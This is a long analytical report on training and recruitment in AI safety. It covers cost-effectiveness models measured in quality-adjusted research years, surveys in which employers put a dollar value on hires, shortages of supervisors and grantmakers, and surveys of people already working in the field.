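The argument is more convincing for people who can start organisations, because they create jobs for others. By 2023, former MATS participants had started three research teams or organisations, including Apollo Research. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that the field does too little recruiting and training, but he suggests that researchers spend more of their own time on it while continuing their research.

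### Counting research years

Funders can't use the multiplier argument to decide whether a $5,000 party is a better buy than a $300,000 course. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published models intended for such comparisons. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs.

One QARY is a year of full-time research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model.

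The modellers give other kinds of work more or less weight. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and research of little relevance to safety counts as zero. Each year of delay reduces the value of research by 20%, and the modellers also allow for people leaving AI. They then add up each participant's work over 60 years:

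QARYs per participant = role weight × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

They do this twice, once with the programme and once without it. The benefit is the difference between the two results, summed over all participants. They divide it by the cost in millions of dollars to get the programme's cost-effectiveness.

In the simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists who would otherwise each spend 60 years on irrelevant research, and raises the relevance of that research from zero to 0.01. This adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per scientist, or 60 in total, which is 600 per $1 million.

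A social event on safety at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, works out like this:

1. The event costs $5,200 and attracts roughly 300 people. At 0.6 QARYs each, the benefit is about 180.
2. Many of those who attend are professors, so weighting people by their role raises the benefit to 400.
3. The modellers then replace the 0.01 with their own estimate of how much the event improves people's research, about 0.05. The benefit rises to 2,100.
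4. Discounting for delay, lower productivity and people leaving AI brings it down to 150.

Dividing 150 by 0.0052 gives about 29,000 QARYs per $1 million. The table compares this with the Center's other estimates.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
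| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The workshop produces more QARYs than the social but spends about $100,000 on prizes. The modellers think that with $75,000 less in prize money it would still produce 250 QARYs, or 7,000 per $1 million. Engineers make up a high share of entrants to the Trojan Detection Challenge, and the modellers expect them to return to their usual work afterwards. The funded scientist and doctoral student are hypothetical people with ten times the average ability, who switch from irrelevant research to research on trojans for as long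 as the funding lasts.

The top three programmes mostly reach people who already do research, and they influence what those people work on. The stipends, student group, summer course and Atlas Fellowship are closer to what this report means by training, but they do much worse. Of these four, only the stipends beat funding the scientist directly. The summer course gains about a ninth as much per dollar as funding the scientist.

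Delay is one reason. The 20% discount makes one research year today worth as much as six in eight years' time, which is about when a student now halfway through college would finish a doctorate. The modellers chose a high discount because new research topics often grow exponentially, so someone who joins a topic with three researchers can influence it far more than someone who joins one with 300. People who think safety research has to wait for more advanced models would disagree. If research became 20% more valuable each year, one research year in eight years' time would be worth more than four today.

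### The assumption behind the 29,000

The social ranks first mainly because it costs only about $15 a person. It would match the funded scientist even if its attendees gained less than one QARY in total, so the estimate of its effect could be badly wrong and the social would still look like a good way to spend $5,200.

The figure of 29,000 is much less secure. It is proportional to the improvement in people's research, which nobody measured. A reader of the published code found that it raises the average relevance score of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257, or about 25%. The reader traced this increase to an apparent assumption that 103 people each improved by 0.2. The code averaged their gains over 400 people, although the model's expected attendance was about 312.

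The reader was surprised that a social could be worth half a QARY per person, and asked where the attendance figure of 103 came from. The modellers had roughly counted the people who stayed for more than five minutes. A few conversations at a party can change a career, and one new collaboration might justify the cost of this social. But the estimate of half a QARY per person requires about a quarter of the people there to change what they work on.

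Another reader couldn't tell how the modellers had chosen the weights for different roles or the ability scores for students in different programmes. The reader wanted to know which of the most important numbers came from evidence, such as feedback surveys, and which were the Center's own opinions.

The modellers describe most of their assumptions as second-hand guesses, made after a short moment of thought and then adjusted for consistency. They calculate that choosing between two plausible views about which research is relevant could change a result by a factor of more than a thousand. They recommend that future studies compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. They never discussed the Atlas figures with Atlas's main organisers, who were too busy, and they counted only its benefits to technical safety research.

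A funder also can't spend $5 million on NeurIPS socials and expect 145,000 QARYs, because only a limited number of people at the conference can be invited. The method counts only research, so it leaves out the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. It would therefore miss most of what the Horizon Fellowship is for and most of the value of training generalists.

The method still helps people find out why they disagree. Two funders who rank a student group differently can check whether they disagree about the students' chances of becoming researchers or about the value of research in 2035. The student group comes first among the four student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. But the QARY figures aren't evidence that training works, because they depend on assumptions about how much each programme changes people's careers.

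### Will newcomers be ready in time?

Training is useful only if people are ready before the decisions they are needed for, and before AI can do their work. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord thought there was plenty of time. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, he advised people working on existential risk to focus first on growing their numbers and improving their skills. He thought most direct work could wait, because research done decades in advance might address the wrong problem, or be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

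He thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He expected growth to slow once the most easily interested people had joined, and warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

At the time, AI experts estimated a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the most prominent researchers gave the same odds for 2050. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2020) modelled periods of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. Ord's reasoning favours direct work more when the timeline is shorter, because recruits have less time to recruit others and it is easier to see which problems matter.

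The time left for training is very uncertain. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading proponent of the view that advanced AI will come soon. He gives a 28% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks during the current US presidential term, and a 35% chance that it will do so during the next one. On this forecast, someone who starts two years of training at the beginning of 2027 has a 72% chance of finishing before AI reaches that level, while someone who finishes a doctorate at the end of 2032 has only a 37% chance. These odds are too high for junior research jobs, which AI could take over before it matches the best experts at everything.

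Ord's own forecast for AI that transforms the world is later and even less certain. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He includes training students in AI safety or governance among the projects that take years but can be very valuable if AI takes longer to arrive. When he met the researcher Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord suspects that people in AI safety may be planning too much around AI arriving early.

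A commenter on Bergal's essay took the opposite view, writing that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems" in research ability. Because the commenter expects AI to overtake the top experts in 2028, they would already put less effort into the early stages of the pipeline.

Kairos had a similar worry and once considered a major change of direction, because it thought that even its best participants needed one to three years to start doing useful work. It now estimates five to nine months, so it has decided to expand its support for student groups. At that pace, someone who joins a programme in January 2027 would start useful work between June and October. If they took one to three years, they would start between January 2028 and January 2030, perhaps after AI had overtaken the experts. Bergal has also often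 seen people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. She thinks short timelines count somewhat against programmes for high-school students, but not against most others.

These reports don't refute the commenter, since Kairos's figures cover only its most promising people. Those people could start useful work within nine months even if half of all newcomers never catch up with AI. If both are true, early-stage programmes depend heavily on finding the fast movers. They also encourage a gamble, because some people move quickly by dropping out of university and may regret it if AI takes until 2038.

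Another commenter replied that little of the field's impact comes from research, and that most comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what could reduce the danger. The commenter added that newcomers can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The sceptic answered that established researchers have little reason to mentor someone who can't help with their research, and that AI could soon take over managing AI agents too. But the sceptic agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

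If the sceptic is right, a programme should become more reluctant to start someone on a long research apprenticeship, but should still train people for policy jobs. The prospect of more funding is another reason to start now. One commenter expects AI safety to receive much more money soon, partly from donors who got rich through Anthropic, and points out that new organisations need time to set up before they can spend it well.

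### Could training speed up AI?

A programme that teaches people how advanced AI works may also supply companies with staff for capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. If that research leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems, the programme could do more harm than good even if most of its graduates work on safety.

MATS responded to this worry in 2023. Only 10% of its participants were undergraduates, and the typical participant was already taking a master's or doctorate in a technical subject, so MATS thought most would have ended up working in AI anyway. It advertised mainly in places where people already cared about AI risk, and it paid much less than an industry internship. It also judged one additional safety researcher to be worth 5–10 additional capabilities researchers, reasoning that many capabilities researchers did work of little importance and that safety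 still had many easy problems to solve.

A commenter on Bergal's essay illustrated the argument with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered an even split very pessimistic. In an analysis of MATS alumni, 49% were working on AI alignment or control, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

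In the same discussion, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, gave a less favourable ratio from his data on alumni careers, with eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. That makes the share in capabilities about four times what the earlier figures imply. The difference may be because some alumni have changed jobs since the earlier count, or because the two counts define the jobs differently. But Kidd now thinks one new safety researcher may balance about 100 new capabilities researchers, although he wouldn't call 10 a crazy estimate. Even at 10, eight safety researchers would far outweigh one capabilities researcher.

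These comparisons use typical researchers, but the greatest harm may come from a few exceptional people. One critic argued that AI safety's early recruiting and advocacy led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic thought that if those companies are counted among its effects, the work has probably done more harm than good.

Bergal replied that anyone who blames early field-building for the companies should also credit it with the whole movement to prevent AI catastrophes. She thinks that without the movement, people would be facing the same dangers more blindly and with less time to prepare. She also expects future programmes to affect the speed of AI much less than early ones may have, because so much other money and interest now drives it. This last point is reasonable when applied to a single extra graduate in 2026, but it doesn't settle whether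 the early work did more good than harm.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that the benefits have to be counted as broadly as the harms. He thought it plausible, though not obvious, that the whole effort had done more harm than good. But he was more interested in the differences between programmes, because he thinks some are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. He roughly judges them by the incentives people will face afterwards. He worries about programmes that largely send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. He favours those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

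By this test, a safety job at an AI company can be a bad outcome, even though MATS would count it as a success. The reason comes from an objection raised in the discussion of Kairos's grant. If AI progress needs one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, and capabilities jobs are easy to fill because they pay well, then the supply of safety researchers limits progress. Each new safety researcher would let a company use nine more capabilities researchers, so even a programme whose graduates all went into safety would speed up AI.

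The one-to-nine requirement is made up, but the mechanism is realistic. The Anthropic trainee's method for blocking jailbreaks, for example, made the company's more capable models harder to misuse and may have helped Anthropic release them sooner. Whether that was good for safety depends on whether the company would otherwise have waited or released the models with weaker protections.

An organiser of a university group defended Kairos by saying that it screens for applicants who care about AI going well, and gets participants to ask whether they should work on safety at AI companies at all. The critic wanted a stronger programme that encourages people to leave their jobs if they think their work is making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of this. MATS could help by publishing how many of its alumni in safety jobs work for companies that build frontier models, since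 the eight-to-one ratio combines them with alumni at independent organisations and governments.

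## What employers say a trained person is worth

The Center for AI Safety's modellers had to guess how much an extra researcher adds. Employers are better placed to judge because they see what their recent hires do. In several surveys, employers have put a dollar value on those hires, with answers ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $10 million.

### Hires worth millions

*What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (80,000 Hours, 2017) reports a 2017 survey of 38 people, most of them senior staff at effective altruism organisations. Some worked on AI safety, at MIRI or at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, while others worked on global poverty or animal welfare. They had to think of a typical recent hire, junior or senior, and say how much money would have made them "indifferent" to such a person not being available for them or anyone else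 to employ until three years later.

In *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 80,000 Hours asked 37 respondents to imagine losing someone already on their staff and name the payment that would leave them "indifferent about that person having to stop working for you or anyone" during the next three years. Typical senior roles were director of research or chief executive, and typical junior roles were research assistant or events organiser.

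| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
| Number of answers (senior, junior) | 24, 23 | 27, 26 |

The median for a senior hire tripled in a year, but this probably doesn't mean senior people became more valuable. The average answer for a senior hire fell slightly. Losing a trained colleague is also worse than waiting for a new one. Respondents in 2018 may also have read the 2017 results, which would have made seven-figure answers seem normal.

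Answers to cruder questions also suggested that organisations needed people more than money. On a scale from 0 to 4, the 2018 respondents rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 2.8 on average and their shortage of money at 1.5. In 2017 the median respondent thought that doubling the organisation's funding would let it do 28% more good, and that doubling its pool of applicants would let it do 40% more.

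One question in these surveys was how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add an AI safety researcher to the community, which is the closest the surveys came to a price for one. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million for someone able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI.

80,000 Hours also asked about timing, and the median answer was that one good hire now was worth two equally able people in two years. This implies a discount rate of 41% a year, twice the rate the Center for AI Safety used. At that rate, almost any long course would look like a poor investment. But a few respondents said they put little value on the second person because they had no use for two people with the same skills.

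### Why were they hiring so slowly?

These organisations had hired only about 30 to 50 people between them in the previous year, and they were turning away people who looked qualified. That is surprising if losing a junior employee for three years costs $450,000, because an employer facing that cost ought to hire almost any competent applicant.

When 80,000 Hours published its *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018), a reader who was hiring for the research organisation Rethink Priorities commented that they were surprised others said they would give up hundreds of thousands of dollars to get a good hire. The reader would not have done so, and reported having no trouble finding junior staff. They said Rethink Priorities was short of money and management time, and was turning away strong applicants.

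Three days later 80,000 Hours published its explanation, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018). A recent hire has already been through selection and training, and managers have learned to trust them. The next hire may turn out badly, and one disgruntled employee can undo the work of several good ones. The organisations had fewer than 30 staff each, so they could absorb only a few newcomers a year. Hiring also takes up the time of senior staff, who could otherwise be making grants or meeting officials.

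One reader replied that employers incur most of these costs after making a job offer, so the survey figures overstate what a person would add by accepting. 80,000 Hours partly agreed, estimating that an employer has incurred about half the costs by the time it makes an offer.

Respondents didn't think higher pay would solve the problem. One guessed in 2017 that a 50% rise in salaries would increase hiring by about 10%, and that the employer would probably have to give existing staff the same rise. Another thought the difficulty of training people and coming to trust them was a bigger problem than a shortage of people who could eventually do the work.

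80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) adds that small differences in output become large differences in net value once the cost of management time is subtracted. In its hypothetical example, each employee takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Someone who produces $150,000 of value is then worth $50,000 to the organisation, someone who produces $110,000 is worth $10,000, and someone who produces $100,000 is worth nothing. An employer could therefore badly want to hire the first person and still be right to reject the third.

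A high answer may also mean that the employer has little use for more money. An organisation that can raise funds whenever it wants would ask for a huge sum before giving up even a fairly ordinary employee.

80,000 Hours concluded that mistakes were probably pushing the figures up, and advised against relying on them in career decisions. Most people seemed to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. 80,000 Hours drafted a better question, in which the employer chooses between two offers from a genie: an applicant who is as far ahead of the next best candidate as the last hire was, or a sum of money given wherever the employer thinks it would do the most good.

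### The second choice and the empty post

In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of decision-makers from effective altruism organisations, and tried to separate measures of value that earlier surveys had conflated. It asked them how much money would compensate them for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much for leaving the post empty. It also asked how much the whole community should want in order to give up a person with the lifetime potential of a typical hire.

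| What the employer or community gets | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| The first choice instead of the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| The first choice instead of an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| One more such person in the community, for life | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

These are averages, and individual answers to the same question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Participants had 30 minutes for the whole survey, which also covered funding, outreach and priorities among causes, and two later said they had felt rushed. The participants led many kinds of effective altruism organisations, and the organisers had chosen them with decisions about branding and funding in mind. The table is therefore not a reliable guide to what AI safety staff are worth to employers.

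A reader noticed that the employers' answers are inconsistent. If employers would otherwise usually hire their second choice, a junior recruit adds $88,737 per job and would have to hold 23 junior jobs to be worth $2,037,500. At three years per job, that would take 69 years. A senior recruit would need 16 jobs, which would take 160 years at ten years each.

The survey's designers replied that it was better to compare a recruit with an empty post. On that basis, the typical respondent valued a recruit's whole career at about five times the first job, and a career could plausibly include that many jobs. Respondents may also have expected people to do more valuable work later in their careers. The reader still thought that, except for a few senior roles, an employer who loses one candidate usually hires another.

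Their disagreement comes down to what happens to the candidate who isn't hired. A commenter on the 2018 survey gave the example of two applicants worth $500,000 and $400,000 a year to the same employer. The employer gains only $100,000 a year by hiring the better one. But if the other applicant takes an equally useful job elsewhere, the world gains nearly the full $500,000 a year from having both applicants rather than only the second.

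The commenter had once accepted that assumption, but by late 2018 they thought a rejected applicant would probably spend a long time unemployed, or keep an ordinary job and donate a modest amount. The person hiring for Rethink Priorities agreed, and described applicants who apply to one organisation after another and just miss out each time. If that is the usual outcome, an additional good applicant is worth much closer to $100,000 than to $500,000.

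### When does a fellowship pay for itself?

The 2024 figures can be turned into a rough test for a training programme. Suppose a fellowship costs $50,000 per fellow, and 80% of its fellows get junior jobs in the field. Each placement then costs $50,000 ÷ 0.8 = $62,500. Some of these people would have got similar jobs anyway, so only part of the placements are counterfactual. The fellowship breaks even when

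share of placements that are counterfactual × value of a junior hire = $62,500

Each counterfactual placement is worth $272,222 if the job would otherwise have stayed empty, so the fellowship needs about 23% of its placements (62,500 ÷ 272,222) to be counterfactual. If a second choice would have taken the job, each counterfactual placement is worth $88,737, and about 70% of placements need to be counterfactual.

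A fellowship could reach 23% even if most of its fellows were already heading for the field. Reaching 70% would be hard for a programme like MATS, because most of its applicants already want this work. If second choices are always available, a fellowship with an 80% placement rate can't break even if it costs more than about $71,000 per fellow. A year of MATS's current stipend would come to $76,800, excluding housing and meals.

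Rethink Priorities drew a far more generous conclusion from the lifetime figures. It said that a project that brings in one typical junior hire a year would seem to warrant a budget of $2 million, and that one with a 10% chance of doing so might justify $200,000. At $2 million per hire, the same imaginary fellowship would break even if about 3% of its placements were counterfactual. Answers that 25 people gave in one sitting can therefore support a threshold of 3%, 23% or 70%, and a funder can't tell from the fellowship's results which one to use.

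The true threshold may be higher than any of these for a typical placement, because a few very large answers pull the averages up. It is also unclear whether respondents subtracted the salary an employer saves when a post is empty. The median value of a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of employing one. Finally, the $50,000 includes only cash spending, not any time researchers spend on fellows that they could have spent on research or supervising staff.

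### Too few supervisors

Technical AI safety organisations now seem to lack supervisors' time more than anything else. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field. Many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but each senior researcher could supervise only a few before the quality of supervision fell, so even organisations with money to spend couldn't take on many beginners. They looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute almost immediately, usually experienced researchers.

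Because they had so little room for mistakes, employers put most trust in having worked with a candidate or in a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew. Research fellowships matter for hiring partly because a mentor watches the fellow work for months. But interviewees said a three-month project was often too short to show whether someone could do research independently or did well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week trials that would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

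AI is making the shortage worse. Interviewees said senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad code that someone else has to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and they expected to need more people who can choose good research directions and manage AI systems. If they are right, a programme that starts training beginners now may be preparing them for jobs that are disappearing.

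The report on the interviews gives impressions rather than counts, and MATS stands to benefit from the finding that fellowships are crucial to hiring. But the main result, that employers have trouble absorbing junior researchers, is awkward for MATS because its fellows are mostly junior. A few larger organisations also said that internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring even when they had people to supervise newcomers.

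The number of trainees keeps growing anyway. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed writing on hiring from about the past three years and reported that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes admit fewer than 3% of applicants. Żurek still thinks new training programmes could do a lot of good if they aim at more senior people or at gaps such as information security. Research managers are particularly scarce, and a good one doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher.

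Żurek had been in the field for only four months and says much of the review rests on what a few organisations publish, above all MATS and Coefficient Giving. The review cites the interviews as evidence of the shortage of supervisors, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

### Generalists

Employers have wanted generalists for a long time. When 80,000 Hours asked in 2018 which kinds of talent organisations would need more of, operations and management tied for first and philosophers came last. In 2024, leadership and strategy had the highest average rating of any skill (6.8 out of 7), and philosophical training had the lowest (3.0).

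Kairos believes AI safety's most severe shortage is now of people to run programmes and operations. In its experience and that of organisations it knows, an advertised research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a job running programmes or operations may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people with the necessary ability, commitment and knowledge of the field. Kairos blames the training programmes, because newcomers who would make good managers see a clear route into research but not into management. Kairos and Constellation started a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists in June 2026.

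Kairos made this case while advertising the residency, so it had a reason to stress the shortage, but its explanation is plausible. Żurek says organisations that need a head of operations have to choose between committed juniors and experienced outsiders who don't share the mission.

Some of the scarcity comes from where employers look. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from people who had organised effective altruism groups. When a reader questioned this, Żurek replied that such people exist but are hard to reach as a group. Another reader still found the claim astounding. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, is over 130 years old and has chapters in every US state, and labour, religious and health movements employ tens of thousands of organisers. An employer who insists on years of familiarity with AI safety will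 find a shortage however many experienced organisers work in other fields.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who run organisations or work on recruitment. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, which was more than they would expect for a more senior job elsewhere. Seven of the 18 professionals at some point felt unable to keep trying. Most of the interviewees had come forward after an earlier article by the same team, so people with a grievance may be over-represented.

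The employers in those interviews also had trouble with hiring. One received 670 applications for a single post. Some applicants had used AI to match their CVs so closely to the advertisement that they couldn't discuss their supposed experience on a call. At one organisation, candidates with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

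### Are there really too few grantmakers?

The shortage of people who decide which projects to fund has caused the most argument. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) guesses that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026. During his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough rejected or long delayed because nobody had time to assess them.

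In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser expects each new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He writes that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, the money usually sits in an account for another year. When a good candidate declines an offer, the post often stays empty instead of going to a slightly worse grantmaker. He is therefore claiming that the larger figure from the 2024 survey applies.

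The $30 million is the amount a grantmaker directs, and how much good it does depends on the projects it funds. If the best grants would go ahead anyway, an additional grantmaker adds only the difference in value between funding the next-best projects and leaving the money unspent for a year.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has worked as a temporary grantmaker, didn't see how the claim could be true. Hazell had told him that the need was for relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. Alexander replied that advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of clever people put effort into applications that have no chance. He had stopped passing such appeals on to friends who seemed suitable.

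Alexander also doubted that good uses for the money were hard to find. He named five organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each spend another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or the other fund is doing harm and should stop.

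Muehlhauser didn't fully agree with Hazell's description. He said several people had joined his team straight from university and quickly directed a lot of money, but a team can take only so many beginners before it needs more managers. Another commenter noted that the recruits he named had all been to Harvard or Oxford. Hazell then said he had been unclear. He thought grantmakers didn't need to be senior, but that senior people were much scarcer.

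On the five organisations, Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient likes might still want money. It might be seeking other funders to avoid depending on one, or it might have found new uses for money since a recent grant. He also said that most of the new staff time would go to working out what the field lacks, designing an organisation to provide it and finding a founder. That takes far longer per dollar granted than answering applications.

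This answers Alexander's dilemma, because Coefficient and the other fund would be hiring for different work. But the case for more grantmakers then depends on whether the new organisations turn out well. One commenter wanted much more evidence of that before joining. Muehlhauser reports strong success so far, and Hazell says the most impressive examples are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't check them.

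Another commenter compared about 50 grantmakers with perhaps 1,400 people in the field, or 28 people per grantmaker. Many of those people work for companies or governments and need no grant, and the commenter thought one grantmaker could handle more than 28. A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that the right comparison was with everyone who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. Nobody knows how many people that is, so the reply can't be checked either.

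Coefficient had extended its deadline for the posts because too few people had applied, but a rejected candidate later quoted an email saying that it had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. When asked why he didn't hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser said that he sometimes did, but that too few candidates met the bar and managers had little time to develop those who fell short.

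### Short of people or short of places?

Some readers of the 2018 survey had already suggested an answer. One thought that effective altruism organisations would take nearly anyone who could lead a research group or run operations without much help, because such people were rare and put little extra load on managers. Junior posts were different, because even a manager who only trained beginners couldn't handle dozens at a time. Another reader wrote that the organisations lacked the "capacity to deploy additional talent", not talent itself.

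The 2026 evidence fits this description well. AI safety is talent-constrained for people who can supervise, manage or start things, and absorption-constrained for junior researchers, largely because it has too few supervisors. Another hundred beginners would do little for an employer who has nobody to manage them. One more capable research manager might open several junior posts, so a programme that produced a few managers could also raise the value of the fellowships that train beginners.

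Money could reduce both shortages, but not immediately. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that the field had received less than $5 billion in total philanthropic funding by mid-2026, and mentions a prediction that it could soon receive that much every year. New organisations would create jobs, but they would also compete for the same experienced managers.

Employers' caution may explain some of the apparent shortage. In 2024 the average respondent valued hiring a second-choice junior candidate at about $190,000 more than leaving the post empty, and a second-choice senior candidate at nearly $1 million more. Employers who believed those figures would seldom leave a job unfilled, yet Coefficient regularly hires fewer people than it planned, and candidates and recruiters describe posts that stay open for months. Either the survey answers are too high, the candidates employers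 reject are much worse than a normal second choice, or employers are too afraid of a bad hire.

Vacancy records could help separate these possibilities, but the public ones are limited. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses three years of AI safety advertisements on 80,000 Hours' job board. Research skills appear in 43% of them, policy in 24% and management in 14%. Of the advertisements from big AI companies, 49% list information security and 37% list research. Of those for leadership jobs, 52% list management and only 9% list research, which supports the complaint that the field trains too many researchers and too few managers.

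A job advertisement shows what an employer wanted, but not whether anyone suitable applied. Job boards also omit posts that employers fill privately, which probably include many senior ones. To show which constraint limits hiring, employers would have to publish how long each post stayed open, how many applicants met the required standard, how many turned down an offer and whether anyone was hired.

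If suitable people are scarce, jobs will stay open because hardly any applicants meet the hiring standard, and employers will make offers to almost everyone who does. If jobs are scarce, they will fill quickly, and employers will turn away many applicants who met the standard. If jobs stay open while good applicants go elsewhere, the problem would be the employer's own hiring.

The count of suitable applicants would depend on how well employers can recognise them. When Open Philanthropy recruited research analysts in 2018, Muehlhauser wrote that its staff often couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into a paid trial. An employer that screens 1,500 applications on paper will reject some people who would have passed such a trial. Following up a sample of the rejected applicants a year later would show how many had found similar work elsewhere, and so whether the 23% or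 the 70% threshold is more accurate.

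## What participants and alumni report

Employers rarely know how a new hire came to apply. Programme participants know more, and funders and organisers have surveyed them repeatedly since 2020. Some surveys ask people who already work in the field what brought them there. Others follow up with everyone who joined a programme to find out where they are now. The two approaches give very different impressions of how much effect training has.

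### Asking people already in the field

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran a survey in autumn 2020. It invited 242 people and 217 replied. That is a high response rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours, though each respondent was paid $200. The funder had asked well-connected advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to name people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to their notice since mid-2017. The rough test was whether an adviser would rather see their second-favourite organisation lose a $150,000 donation than see the person permanently shut out of the field. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about.

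In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose describes how respondents divided the credit for their careers. Asked about the few largest influences, they gave roughly 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to specific people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to groups and discussion forums. Some individuals got as much credit as whole organisations just by giving advice and introducing people to each other. The funder had thought a handful of efforts might matter over 100 times more than the rest, but respondents spread the credit much more evenly. Student groups did better than other local groups, and four of them (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) got about half of all the credit given to groups.

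A similar survey in 2023 had 329 respondents. They worked at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, or were promising people early in their careers. They were asked to list the four most important influences on their current path, with no suggested answers, and some wrote things like "my partner". According to Bergal, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

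| Influence named among the top four | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (online) | 5 | 2% |

The survey mostly picked up influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, so MATS's low score is no guide to what the program does now.

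The 60% is also easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 students join AI safety groups and 50 of them end up working in the field, 40 of whom would have done so without a group. A survey of the field reaches those 50, and most of them name the group. It misses the 950 who went elsewhere, and it can't distinguish the ten people the groups recruited from the 40 who would have joined the field anyway. The result would be the same if the groups had also put off 30 students who would otherwise have joined. Rose makes this point about the 2020 survey, calling it "primarily data about success stories".

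Bergal points out further problems with the 2023 sample. Coefficient found some respondents through organisations that do field-building themselves, and people may have thought first of programmes Coefficient had funded because it was asking the questions. She says her team tries to correct for this when it uses the data.

Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its own users, 61% said it had influenced their careers more than any other resource connected with effective altruism. In the funder's survey a year later, 20% put it in their top four. The questions differ, but most of the gap must come from 80,000 Hours surveying people who already use it.

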